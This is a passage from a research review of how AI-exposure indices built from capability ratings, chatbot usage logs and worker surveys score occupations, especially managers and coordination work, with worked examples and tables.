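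The level affects how many workers appear exposed, and which ones. On average, the best-paid fifth of workers score 2.8 times as high as the worst-paid fifth under the benchmark, 3.9 times as high under the equal-weights version of the new index, and 4.9 times as high under the version weighted by Claude use. A retraining programme that used the Claude-weighted version would direct more of its money to well-paid workers, partly because Claude's users do a lot of office work.

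### What the scores measure

Raters can agree on a score that measures something other than exposure to AI. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what its name suggests. Rai found that two popular exposure scores largely re-label the cognitive content of jobs. If that is right, a high score mostly indicates a desk job.

The 2023 data partly support this. Eloundou and colleagues found that earlier indices of automation and AI, together with pay, account for 60% to 72% of the variation in their scores. Most of those indices predate modern language models. The remaining variation could be new information about AI, but some of it must be rating error, because human raters and GPT-4 often disagreed.

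Task-level data give a similar impression. Mouchel and colleagues checked their index against a separate classification that counts 42% of tasks as physical. The benchmark's average half-credit score is 0.12 for those tasks and 0.35 for all tasks, which implies about 0.52 for the rest. The difference between physical and other tasks accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in task scores. But it does little to distinguish managers from one another, because most of their work is not physical.

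Eloundou and colleagues compared their human-rated exposure scores with O*NET's ratings of how important each skill is to a job. Jobs that rely on writing and programming scored higher, while those that rely on critical thinking and monitoring scored lower. Monitoring here means assessing the performance of oneself, other people or an organization. The raters in 2023 therefore considered the evaluative parts of management less exposed than the written parts. Current systems are much better at checking work, so this is one of the patterns most likely to have changed.

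How exposed an occupation appears to be can depend heavily on what the index measures. The indices use different scales, but percentiles make them comparable. General and operations managers are at the 62nd percentile on the ability-based index from Felten and colleagues, the 88th on the 2023 full-credit score and the 33rd on a Microsoft index built from usage data. The International Labour Organization's 2025 index, which rates international occupations, puts their closest equivalents at the 77th. Singulariki's O*NET profile combines some of these measures into a single 60th percentile, but an average of indices that measure abilities, possible software and actual use does not measure any one of them.

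Matching occupations across classifications also adds uncertainty. General and operations managers correspond to seven occupations in the international classification, whose exposure on the International Labour Organization's index ranges from 34% for managers of care services for older people to 47% for branch managers in finance and insurance. A percentile for the combined group doesn't show that range.

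Two checks can show whether a score adds anything to a measure of desk work. Researchers can test whether the score still separates occupations that have similar cognitive content in older O*NET data. They can also ask workers to label a random sample of tasks from their own jobs, including tasks on which the models disagree. Mouchel and colleagues say this kind of comparison would be the best replacement for their weakest validation, since nobody outside the project has yet checked their labels against workers' judgments.

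### Indices of what AI could learn

These indices all describe AI at one point in time, and the system raters had in mind in 2023 is long out of date. A newer approach rates tasks by whether AI could learn to do them through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying a task many times and receiving a score for each attempt. This method works best where a computer can judge the result quickly and cheaply.

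This would rank managers' tasks differently. A program can check within seconds whether a staff schedule covers every shift and respects everyone's holidays, so a model could practise on millions of schedules. It may take months to learn whether a conversation improved an employee's work, and each conversation happens only once. Reviewing drafts falls between the two, because a firm may have thousands of old drafts with the reviewers' corrections. Such an index is a better guide to which tasks AI may do next than to what it can do today. It also gives little indication of whether employees would accept the result.

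In their June 2026 review, Putka and colleagues propose 16 AI indices that O*NET itself could publish. Official scores would have a documented method, and the programme could update them along with the database. Different studies could also use the same numbers more easily. But with 16 indices, a researcher could try several and report the one that gives the clearest result. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the main index before looking at any outcomes and giving a reason that relates to the AI tool being studied. For instance, a study of scheduling software that needs access to a firm's calendars should use an index that counts software-dependent exposure.

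### What to report

A study that uses a capability-based score should report:

- the AI system the raters had in mind, the date of the ratings, and which people or models made them;
- the main result with a tool credit of 0, 0.5 and 1 or, in a study of particular firms, which software connections each firm has;
- the mean score and the rank correlation under at least one other rating model, calculated for the occupations in the study;
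- how many labels change when the wording of the prompt changes;
- the task labels for each managerial occupation, with a sample checked by people who do the job;
- the correlation between the score and an older measure of cognitive work.

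## Scoring tasks by what AI is used for

A usage-based index scores a task by how often people use an AI product for it. The scores come from chatbot conversations, which only the AI companies hold, so the companies have built the best-known indices themselves. Anthropic publishes one based on Claude, and Microsoft publishes one based on its chatbot Copilot. Outside researchers get the scores and some totals, but not the conversations.

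### From conversations to tasks

The logs don't record users' jobs, so an AI model has to infer the work from the text. Anthropic's classifier turns each conversation and each O*NET task description into a list of numbers, then assigns the conversation to the task with the closest numbers. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Microsoft's index, instead matched each conversation with every relevant activity among O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, separately for what the user wanted and what the AI did. For example, a user may want to settle a billing dispute while the AI explains the rules and drafts a letter. In 40% of conversations, the user's activities and the AI's did not overlap.

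Both methods make mistakes. Tomlinson and colleagues compared the AI's labels with human labels on 195 conversations, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between the AI and people. The boundaries between activities are vague, so there is often no correct label.

Common office work causes a larger error. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) cites a finding by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher that OpenAI's classifier assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to the task of editing written materials or documents. Only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list this task. Many of those conversations must have come from people in other jobs, including managers editing memos, but the classifier credited them to editors and similar occupations.

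### Anthropic's observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, call their measure observed exposure. The score for a task is

task score = usage gate × feasibility gate × (0.5 + 0.5 × automated share)

The usage gate is 1 if the task has at least 100 work-related uses in the data and 0 otherwise. The data are from August and November 2025. 100 uses is about 0.0025% of the traffic, so the total is about four million. The gate protects users' privacy and removes tasks with too few uses to measure reliably.

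The feasibility gate is 1 for tasks with a half-credit score of at least 0.5 in the 2023 labels from Eloundou and colleagues, and 0 for tasks labeled E0.

The automated share is the share of a task's use in which people hand the work over to Claude instead of doing it with Claude. A task that people only do together with Claude scores 0.5, and one that they always hand over scores 1. According to *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025), Anthropic counts checking and improving work, refining it over several rounds, and learning as working together. So if a manager asks Claude to check a subordinate's draft, that use would probably count at only half weight, even if Claude did the whole first review.

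An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by Claude's estimates of how much time each task takes. The next table applies this formula to the invented supervisor from the earlier example of task weights, using invented usage figures.

| Task | Share of time | Work-related uses | Half-credit score | Automated share | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer staff questions in person | 25% | 400 | 0 | 30% | 0 |
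| Review status reports | 25% | 900 | 1 | 40% | 0.70 |
| Prepare the staff schedule | 30% | 80 | 0.5 | 80% | 0 |
| Write a round of appraisals | 16% | 2,000 | 1 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Draft the budget request | 4% | 150 | 1 | 20% | 0.60 |

The supervisor's score is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.16 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.28. Twenty more conversations about staff schedules would move that task past the usage threshold and raise the score to 0.55.

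This threshold could easily matter for managers, because many occupations have nearly the same coordination tasks, and Massenkoff and McCrory split uses among very similar O*NET tasks. If 1,200 conversations about staff schedules were divided evenly among similar tasks in 15 occupations, each task would get 80 and score 0.

Above the threshold, a task with 100 uses gets the same score as one with 100,000 if people automate them equally often. The index therefore can't show that use of a tool has grown a hundredfold since it passed the threshold.

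Most scores are low. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match scored above zero. Computer programmers have the highest occupation score, at 75%, while 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) reports an average occupation score of 0.08. Yu points out that these scores do not measure the percentage of workers who use AI or the share of working time it has taken over.

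Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involved a judgment call, such as where to put the threshold and how much less weight to give joint work. They found that occupations ranked almost the same under many alternative choices. As with capability-based scores, though, the ranking may be less stable among managerial occupations.

### The filter taken from the 2023 labels

The feasibility gate makes the usage index depend on the capability index. If the 2023 raters decided that AI could not halve the time for a task, its observed exposure is zero no matter how many people use Claude for it. For example, if managers start rehearsing difficult conversations with Claude before appraisals, none of this use will count if the task has an E0 label.

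The gate discards little of Claude's observed use, since tasks with that label make up only 3% of it. But the gate makes it hard to test one index against the other. Mouchel and colleagues checked how well the 2023 labels predict which tasks people use Claude for, using 3,391 tasks, of which 257 had a positive score. Given one task with recorded use and one without, the labels rank the used task higher 76.6% of the time, counting ties as half.

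Much of that success is automatic, because 1,528 of the unused tasks had failed the feasibility gate and had to score zero. A rating that identified these tasks and guessed at random among the rest would be right 74.4% of the time. Among the 1,863 tasks that passed the gate, the labels were right 54.3% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The 2023 labels are therefore a poor guide to which feasible tasks people actually bring to Claude, and a high correlation between the two indices is weak evidence for either.

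### Microsoft's applicability score

Microsoft's index has no such filter. Tomlinson and colleagues analysed about 100,000 US conversations with the free consumer version of Copilot, from January to September 2024, and used another 100,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down to check how well the AI had done. For each occupation they compute

score = sum of (coverage gate × completion rate × scope share × importance weight)

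over all the intermediate activities in the job. The coverage gate is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of all activity in the sample. A conversation that matches four activities counts as a quarter for each, so the threshold is equivalent to about 50 whole conversations. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI finished what the user asked for. The scope share is the share in which it showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The importance weight comes from O*NET's task ratings.

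Suppose an occupation has three activities. Writing reports has a weight of 0.5, a completion rate of 0.9 and a scope share of 0.6, so it adds 0.27 to the occupation's score. Scheduling has a weight of 0.3, a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope share of 0.2, so it adds 0.05. Resolving disputes has a weight of 0.2 but is too rare in the logs to count. The total is 0.32. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate this score once from users' goals and once from the AI's actions, leaving physical tasks out of the second calculation, and average the two.

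Adjusting for completion and scope is an advantage over Anthropic's index, which counts failed and successful attempts the same. But the completion adjustment depends on an AI classifier's judgment of whether the AI finished the task. Across activities, the classifier's judgments correlate with users' thumbs ratings at above 0.75. On individual conversations in another dataset, it agreed with two human raters at only 0.29 and 0.12 on the same scale as before, and the humans agreed with each other at only 0.25. The classifier is therefore more credible for average completion rates than for single conversations.

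Tomlinson and colleagues set the coverage threshold at 0.05% partly for convenience, because it left the fewest occupations with all or none of their activities covered and so made occupations easier to compare. They warn that the level of the scores depends strongly on this choice, but the order of occupations does not.

The employment-weighted correlation between Microsoft's index and the 2023 capability scores is 0.73. Since Microsoft didn't use the 2023 labels to build its index, this is better evidence that the two measure something in common. However, Microsoft counts Copilot use for an activity toward every occupation that includes it. If students often ask Copilot to explain things, the scores of all jobs that involve explaining things go up, even if nobody in those jobs uses Copilot.

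### Whose conversations are in the logs

People who use Claude are not a random sample of workers. Yin and Ogut measure the difference with a ratio:

representation ratio = occupation's share of the platform's conversations / its share of employment

A ratio of 1 means that an occupation is as common on the platform as in the workforce. The table gives the ratios for six occupation groups, using Claude conversations from February 2026. Enterprise use means use through Anthropic's API, which lets companies' programs call Claude directly. The last column comes from a December 2024 survey that asked workers whether they had used generative AI at work in the past month.

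| Occupation group | Share of employment | Share of consumer use | Consumer ratio | Share of enterprise use | Enterprise ratio | Workers who use AI (survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% | 15.2 | 47.9% |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.5 | 33.5% |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.5 | 18.5% |
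| Business and financial | 6.7% | 4.8% | 0.7 | 3.5% | 0.5 | 40.0% |
| **Management** | **7.1%** | **4.3%** | **0.6** | **3.4%** | **0.5** | **45.2%** |
| Food preparation | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 11.9% |

Management is underrepresented in both channels. Its row covers only the codes starting with 11, so it leaves out first-line supervisors.

The ratio's numerator is the share of conversations that the classifier assigned to an occupation's tasks, which can differ from the share that came from people in that occupation. A sales manager who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet formula may well add to the computer group's total. Yin and Ogut describe the ratio as the make-up of the platform's users, but it also includes these classification errors.

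The mix also changes over time. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, fourteen months apart, the rank correlation of occupations' shares was 0.85, yet 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Anthropic launched Claude Code, its coding product, during that period. Researchers who treat an occupation's usage score as a fixed trait will get different results depending on which release they use.

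### What selection does to an estimate

Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of score matters by estimating the same employment regression with ten usage-based scores. They used US census survey data on 13.1 million person-years from 2015 to 2024 and compared how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with higher and lower scores. All ten estimates were negative. An increase of one standard deviation in the score from the first release of consumer Claude data was associated with 0.12 percentage points lower employment. For the fifth release, the figure was 0.22 points, 1.9 times as much. Some of the spread could come from differences in the samples, which ranged from 8.6 to 12.3 million person-years because some scores are missing for some occupations.

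They also rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's index separately from consumer and enterprise data. The consumer version gave estimates of −0.08 to −0.10 in all three releases that have both channels. The enterprise version gave estimates of 0.02 to 0.06, none statistically different from zero. Using the enterprise conversation shares directly instead of the index gives negative estimates too, of about −0.15. So the sign depends both on whose logs the researcher uses and on how the researcher turns them into a score.

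Next, Yin and Ogut tried to remove the effect of selection between occupations. In their model, a platform score is the true exposure multiplied by the representation ratio, plus errors. Suppose the true exposure is 0.6 for programmers and 0.4 for managers. With ratios of 9.5 and 0.6, the platform scores are 5.7 and 0.24, so programmers score about 24 times as high as managers when their true exposure is only 1.5 times as high. Dividing each score by its ratio restores 0.6 and 0.4.

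Reweighting can't correct selection within an occupation. If the managers on Claude use it mostly for writing, the tasks in their logs might have an average exposure of 0.7 instead of 0.4, and the reweighted score would still be 0.7. Nobody has the data needed to fix this, which would show how a representative sample of managers divides its time among O*NET's tasks.

| Regression | Original estimate | Reweighted estimate | Reduction |
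|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, Massenkoff and McCrory's index | −0.139 | −0.010 | 93% |
| Employment, Microsoft's index | −0.191 | −0.110 | 42% |
| Projected job growth 2024–2034, Massenkoff and McCrory's index | −0.70 | −0.38 | 45% |

All figures are percentage points per standard deviation of the score. Microsoft's score changes less, which Yin and Ogut attribute to its users being more similar to the workforce as a whole.

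The 93% figure probably overstates the problem. Dividing by the ratio is the right correction for a score that rises in proportion to an occupation's share of conversations, but Massenkoff and McCrory's published score doesn't rise with use above the threshold. If two occupations have the same score and the same number of conversations, but one has ten times as many workers, the correction makes the larger one's score ten times the other's. This may explain why reweighting changes the most exposed jobs from statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large occupations.

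### When the two estimates are bounds

Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range that contains the true effect. They say this requires that selection within occupations bias the estimate in the same direction as selection between occupations, without reversing the order of the two estimates. They can't test this condition with existing data, but they find it plausible because early users probably pick the tasks where AI helps most, just as the occupations where it helps most adopt it first.

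But that condition doesn't seem to produce the range. Suppose the two biases add up. The original estimate is −0.139 and the reweighted one is −0.010, so selection between occupations contributed −0.129. If selection within occupations contributed another −0.03, in the same direction, the true effect would be −0.010 + 0.03 = +0.02, which is outside the range. If it contributed +0.03, the true effect would be −0.04, which is inside.

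The two estimates bound the true value only if the bias that remains after reweighting runs in the opposite direction from the bias that reweighting removed, and is no larger. Reweighting must also have correctly removed selection between occupations, which is doubtful for the index with the threshold. Reporting both estimates as a sensitivity test is safer. If a result about managers vanishes after reweighting, the researcher should not rely on it, but a result that survives could still be biased.

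Steele and Cruz combine usage data from Claude and ChatGPT. Yin and Ogut show that averaging across platforms reduces the error from selection if the platforms overrepresent different occupations. Averaging does not remove errors the platforms share, such as having few conversations from kitchens and building sites.

### Coordination that leaves no conversation

Some of the most important uses of AI for managers never reach these logs. Suppose six people hold a half-hour status meeting every week. Their firm connects an AI agent to its project software to write a weekly summary, so the team cancels the meeting. This saves three working hours a week, but no employee has a conversation with a chatbot. If the agent runs on Claude through Anthropic's API, the summary is one use among millions, and the classifier may assign it to an office clerk's task. If it runs on another company's model, Anthropic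 has no record of it.

Microsoft's data also leave out the AI features in firms' email, calendar and meeting software, where a lot of scheduling and note-taking happens, because the data come from its free chatbot. Anthropic's enterprise data cover more of this kind of use, but they include only companies that connect to Claude directly through Anthropic, and Anthropic can't see what happens to Claude's output inside the customer's software. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business use through its API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% in its chat product.

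Newer releases cover more products. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) includes Cowork and Claude Code as well as chat, and finds that what people get from a session depends heavily on the product. For example, chat and Cowork give more explanations than Claude Code. The wider coverage helps researchers see more kinds of work, but a change in an occupation's score between releases could now reflect a new product in the data.

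An occupation's recorded AI usage can also fall when AI replaces its workers, even though AI is doing more of the work. If dispatchers use Claude to draft schedules, their occupation's usage rises. If the firm then automates scheduling completely and lays them off, their conversations with Claude stop. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data detect AI that helps its current users better than AI that has replaced workers.

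### Asking workers instead

Surveys of workers include people who don't use AI, and they ask about all AI products at once. The survey figures in the table above come from the Real-Time Population Survey, run by Bick, Blandin and Deming. It found that 45.2% of managers had used generative AI at work, almost as many as the 47.9% in computer and mathematical jobs. The Claude logs alone would suggest a much larger difference between the two groups.

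Dividing each group's share of consumer conversations by its share of employment and its rate of AI use gives 32.3 / (3.4 × 0.479) = 19.8 for computer jobs and 4.3 / (7.1 × 0.452) = 1.3 for managers. For each worker who uses AI, the logs therefore contain roughly 15 times as many conversations on computing tasks as on managers' tasks, though the figures come from different years. Low adoption can't explain this gap, because the calculation already adjusts for it. More likely, managers use AI less intensively, use other products such as ChatGPT or Copilot instead of Claude, or do work with it that the classifier assigns to other occupations.

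Surveys and chat logs also differ on which tasks people do with AI. According to Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher, the top 5% of tasks account for 57% of use in chat logs but only 19% in workers' reports, and the correlation between the two sources is below 0.4. Part of this gap is because the classifier assigns too many conversations to generic tasks.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. When Yin and Ogut repeated the regression on projected job growth with the survey's rate of AI use in place of the usage index, projected growth was 1.67 points higher per standard deviation of use, instead of 0.70 points lower.

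Surveys have weaknesses too. This one recruits people online and weights the answers, so it is not a random sample of workers. It has estimates for only 270 detailed occupations, and the published table gives a single figure of 11.9% for food preparation, cleaning, security and several other service jobs because each had too few respondents. Its yes-or-no question about the past month does not distinguish a manager who tried a chatbot once from one who uses it every day to schedule a team. Workers can also report only the AI they know about, so people whose meeting was replaced by an AI-written Sunday-night summary might not mention it.

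## What the indices say about managers and what they miss

Managers rank very differently across the capability and usage indices. The next table compares general and operations managers with project management specialists, two occupations that do a lot of coordination. The figures are percentiles among all occupations, from Singulariki's O*NET profiles of general managers and project managers. For the oldest index, Frey and Osborne's from 2013, machine-learning experts judged whether computers could take over whole occupations.

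| Index | What it is based on | General and operations managers | Project management specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Experts' judgments of occupations | 32 | No score |
| Felten and colleagues | AI's links to human abilities | 62 | No score |
| 2023 full-credit score | Tasks AI could speed up, alone or with added software | 88 | 95 |
| Microsoft | Copilot conversations | 33 | 63 |
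| Singulariki's composite | Several of the recent indices | 60 | 81 |

General managers rate 55 points higher on the full-credit score than on Microsoft's index. The full-credit score includes, at full weight, work that AI could speed up only with extra software, while Microsoft's index is based on what people use a chatbot for, and few people use one for work such as directing a department.

The gap for project managers is smaller, at 32 points. Many of their tasks produce the kind of document people ask a chatbot to write, such as a status presentation or a progress report.

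In Anthropic's data, the general manager tasks most often handed to Claude are reviewing performance data and developing marketing strategies. Developing marketing strategies is not coordination, and much of that use may come from marketing staff.

The age of an index also matters. In *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the correlation between exposure and wages is −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's 2013 index, 0.42 for the 2023 scores and 0.54 for the index from Felten and colleagues. Frey and Osborne's experts assumed that AI would remain unable to do most creative, social and nonroutine cognitive work. General managers, who earn a median of $102,950, rank low on the 2013 index and higher on most of the newer ones, as these correlations would suggest.

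Results for "managers" can also depend on which occupations a researcher includes. When weighted by Claude use, Mouchel and colleagues' index is lower than the 2023 benchmark in 20 of 22 broad occupation groups, including management. One of the two exceptions is business and financial operations, where the average rises from 0.52 to 0.55. O*NET puts project management specialists in that group, so a study that keeps only the management codes leaves them out.

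### An index for coordination work

None of these scores separates coordination from the rest of the job. Coordination intensity, described earlier, doesn't show how much of the work AI could do. To measure that, a researcher could sort each task into one of four groups and then score the exposure of each group:

- routine coordination, which means collecting and passing on information, arranging work and checking progress;
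- consequential decisions, which commit money, people or the firm to something that is hard to reverse;
- people development, which means hiring, training, evaluating and giving feedback;
- own production, which is work that somebody who manages nobody could also do.

The 2023 labels can't distinguish these groups for general managers because nearly all of their tasks have the same label, so every group would get a half-credit score of about 0.5. The labels below follow the 2026 rules from Mouchel and colleagues, which assume a more capable AI agent and label each task by its longest part. As before, E1 means that the AI alone could halve the time, E2 that it could do so only with extra software, internal access or image capabilities, and E0 that it could not halve the time.

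The tasks come from O*NET OnLine for general managers and from O*NET's list for project managers, in shortened form. **All the group and exposure labels are the author's own judgments, not published data.**

| Group | General and operations managers (17 tasks) | Project management specialists (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine coordination | Review performance data (E1); prepare staff schedules (E1); direct administrative activities (E2); plan activities with other department managers (E2); monitor suppliers (E2); manage the movement of goods (E2); oversee environmental programmes (E2); direct and coordinate departments (E0); direct departments such as purchasing (E0) | Assign duties (E1); create status presentations (E1); update project plans (E1); identify resource needs (E1); schedule project activities (E1); prepare budget and progress reports (E1); report status to managers (E1); request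 and review updates (E1); monitor costs (E2); monitor milestones (E2); confer with staff to resolve problems (E0); schedule or facilitate meetings (E0) |
| Consequential decisions | Direct budget activities (E2); set prices (E2); establish policies (E0); recommend sites and oversee building work (E0) | Select vendors (E1); propose or approve changes to plans (E2); determine requirements with stakeholders (E0); negotiate for resources (E0) |
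| People development | Select, train and evaluate staff (E0) | Monitor performance and give feedback (E0); recruit staff (E0) |
| Own production | Develop marketing strategies (E1); plan store layouts (E2); work on the sales floor (E0) | Produce project documents (E1); check and submit deliverables (E2) |

Some of these labels are close calls. Scheduling a meeting would be E1 on its own, but O*NET combines it with running the meeting, which takes longer. Selecting vendors is a decision, but most of the time goes into finding and comparing them, which an agent can do.

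With a half credit for E2, the labels give these averages:

| Group | General managers: tasks | General managers: exposure | Project managers: tasks | Project managers: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coordination | 9 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Consequential decisions | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.38 |
| People development | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Own production | 3 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 |
| **All tasks** | **17** | **0.41** | **20** | **0.60** |

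An occupation's exposed coordination is its share of coordination tasks multiplied by their average exposure. This is 9/17 × 0.50 = 0.26 for general managers and 12/20 × 0.75 = 0.45 for project managers, so the average project manager has more coordination work that AI could speed up. But the United States has about 3.6 million general managers and 1.0 million project managers, so general managers have about twice as much of this work in total, equivalent to 950,000 jobs compared with 450,000 for project managers. These figures assume that all tasks take equally long, and they are not estimates of how many jobs firms could cut.

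Project managers score higher than general managers on exposed coordination whether E2 gets no credit or full credit, but the size of the gap changes. With no credit, project managers score 0.40 and general managers 0.12, a more than threefold difference. With full credit, the scores are 0.50 and 0.41, so project managers score only about a fifth higher.

The score also depends on where the boundaries between groups are drawn. Updating a project plan and identifying resource needs are arguably consequential decisions, and moving those two tasks into that group would lower the project managers' score from 0.45 to 0.35.

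These calculations weight every task equally because O*NET's 2024 profile of project managers had no task ratings. For general managers, O*NET marks nine of the 17 tasks as core, and counting those twice would raise their exposed coordination from 0.26 to 0.31. Singulariki lists twelve tasks as core, but these are the twelve with the highest importance ratings. Using O*NET's own marks would lower the stricter rater's half-credit score in the earlier example from 0.43 to 0.42.

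Labels from one person are weak evidence. Putka and colleagues point out that people who know a job well often don't know what AI can do, and that AI experts often don't know the job. The replication by Yin and colleagues found that AI raters disagree most about supervisory roles. A serious version of this index would need several raters, including people who do the work, and would report how often the raters put the same task in different groups.

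Managers may also use AI for people development even though it scores zero. In one of Mouchel and colleagues' samples, 304 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use have an E0 rating in their Claude-weighted index. Most of the 304 include some drafting or documentation, but other work takes up most of the time, as in the staff appraisals described earlier.

Extending the index to all occupations would take about 19,000 task labels. It would take less work to label O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities once and apply the labels to every occupation that includes them. But activities are often too broad for a single label. One of the general managers' activities is monitoring the performance of "organizational members or partners". This covers both monitoring a supplier, which is routine coordination, and monitoring an employee to give feedback, which is people development.

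### Coordination lies between jobs

Even with perfect labels, this index would cover only one side of coordination. One of a project manager's tasks is to request and review project updates, which engineers or designers write. If AI drafts those updates from the team's project software, they may arrive on time and include the information the manager used to ask for. The manager saves time, but the exposure is in the engineers' or designers' tasks.

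A manager's load therefore depends on the subordinates' work as well as the manager's own. Suppose a tool cuts the time per question by a share b and the number of questions that subordinates ask by a share a. The time the manager needs for each subordinate then falls by

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Two hypothetical operations managers each lead eight people, one at a help desk and the other at a cleaning service. A new tool cuts the time each manager spends on a question by 20%. Their staff can also ask an AI assistant, which removes 40% of the questions that help desk staff used to bring to their manager. It removes only 5% of the cleaners' questions, which are mostly about keys, supplies and absences.

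The help desk manager's time per person falls by 52%, which raises the possible span from 8 to 16.7. The cleaning manager's time per person falls by 24%, which raises the possible span to 10.5. Both are general and operations managers, so they have the same exposure score.

Researchers could build an index for pairs of occupations, with *a* taken from the subordinates' tasks and *b* from the manager's. But they would need to know which occupations report to which, and O*NET doesn't have that data. The ILO brief links occupations by shared skills and career moves instead. A nurse and a hospital's finance director may be far apart in such a network even if one staffing decision affects them both.

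In the model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a change in one span of control also affects the number of people at every level below it. Suppose a firm has 5 directors, who each lead 5 managers, who each lead 10 workers, for a total of 25 managers and 250 workers. If a tool lets each director lead 8 managers, the firm can grow to 40 managers and 400 workers with the same directors. If the firm doesn't grow, it needs only 4 directors for its 25 managers. The managers' own tasks are the same in both cases.

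People also use coordination to negotiate, which a task list can't express. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. In the management cases, which included automated shift scheduling, the AI directed work and displaced the social structures through which people had negotiated and learned it. Workers then needed ways to question the system's patterns. The AI prepares the schedule, which is the task O*NET lists, but if nobody can explain why the same person always gets the Sunday shift, the manager may spend some of the time saved dealing with complaints. Only five of the interviews were in management, so they show that this displacement can happen but not how often.

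Sometimes the link between two jobs disappears. Law and Varanasi (2025), in *Generative AI & Changing Work*, reviewed 23 mostly qualitative studies of how workers in 18 occupations use generative AI. Some workers had begun asking AI for things they would previously have asked of peers or subordinates. If a manager gets summaries from AI instead of a junior analyst, the manager's tasks become faster, but the analyst loses work.

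### Tasks that depend on one another

Exposure indices add up task scores as if the tasks were independent. In their review for the O*NET programme, Putka and colleagues concede that job performance may not be "a 'sum of its parts'", and that adding up scores can miss how tasks depend on one another and the order in which people do them. They also say that AI research has rarely examined this.

The order of tasks can change how much time AI saves. Consider five weekly tasks of a project manager, each of which takes an hour:

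1. request and review updates;
2. talk to staff about problems;
3. revise the project plan;
4. run the project meeting;
5. report status to senior managers.

Suppose a project manager does five tasks in this order: collecting updates, talking to staff, revising the plan, running a meeting and writing the status report. An AI agent can do the first, third and fifth, which saves three hours. The project manager needs 40 minutes to set up and check each separate piece of work, so the three checks take two hours and the net saving is one hour. Now suppose the firm changes the routine so that the agent does its three tasks in one go. The project manager checks everything once, then talks to staff and runs the meeting, and the net saving rises to 2 hours and 20 minutes. The exposure score is 0.6 in both cases, because the agent can do three of the five tasks.

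The drawback of the new order is that the status report no longer reflects what people said in the meeting. Whether that matters depends on the project, and the firm may need a second, shorter report afterwards.

Demirer and colleagues built a formal model of this kind of work, in which AI takes over runs of neighbouring steps and firms regroup the remaining steps into new jobs. In their critique of exposure scores, Lund and colleagues describe this model and suggest adding data on how tasks depend on one another, which could come from job postings and studies of workflows. Postings seem a poor source of this data for managers' work. A posting for a project manager may list running meetings and writing reports, but it is unlikely to show which comes first or who has to approve the report.

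Putka and colleagues propose instead giving AI models the whole occupation, with its description and full task list, and asking them to rate it directly. O*NET could then compare this rating with the average of the task scores. A large difference would suggest that dependence between tasks matters in that occupation. But the rating would be hard to check, since the model would have to infer the order of the work from a list that doesn't include it. The rating would also cover only the tasks within one job, so it could not capture the updates that an engineer writes and a project manager reads.

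### Freed time and new work

When AI speeds up coordination, managers may not use the time saved to manage more people. Suppose a manager spends 24 hours a week on eight subordinates, or three hours each. A tool that cuts this to 1.8 hours each frees 9.6 hours a week. The manager could then lead 13 people in the original 24 hours, or keep the same eight and spend the freed time with customers. In the second case, the firm would need as many managers as before.

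Law and Varanasi found that many workers used the time in the second way, handing peripheral tasks to AI and spending more time on the core of their jobs. For managers, the core could be coaching staff or individual work such as serving customers, depending on the firm. Most of the studies in the review covered technology and design jobs between 2022 and mid-2024, so the pattern may differ among managers whose firms use AI to cut costs.

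The same review describes a new kind of work, monitoring and refining what the AI produces, which Law and Varanasi call "AI managerial labor". Their evidence predates current AI agents, which can work on a task for hours and may therefore give people less to correct but more to check at once.

None of the 37 tasks in the two O*NET lists mentions AI. Suppose a project manager spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on exposed tasks that take half as long with AI. The gross saving is 10 hours. If the manager spends 6 hours giving AI agents instructions and checking their work, the net saving is 4 hours. An index that leaves out this new task overstates the saving by a factor of 2.5.

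Adding a task such as "supervise AI agents" to O*NET's task list would not be enough to measure managers' exposure to AI. Raters would still have to decide whether AI could halve the time the task takes. One agent can check another's work, but a firm that requires a named person to approve each payment or contract will still need that person's time, however good the agents are.

### Equal exposure, opposite effects

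These omissions can change the direction of an index's prediction as well as its size. The next table describes two invented employers, a claims office and a design agency. Each has 800 workers, and each worker takes up 12.5% of a manager's time, so each employer needs 100 managers. Of the 12.5%, 10 points are routine coordination and 2.5 are decisions that only a person can make. AI could halve the time spent on coordination but not the time spent on decisions. Both groups of managers therefore have a time-weighted exposure score of 10 / 12.5 = 0.8.

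| Share of a manager's time per worker | Claims office | Design agency |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Routine coordination after AI | 5% | 5% |
| Decisions after AI | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Checking workers' AI-assisted output | 0% | 7.5% |
| **Total after AI** | **7.5%** | **15%** |
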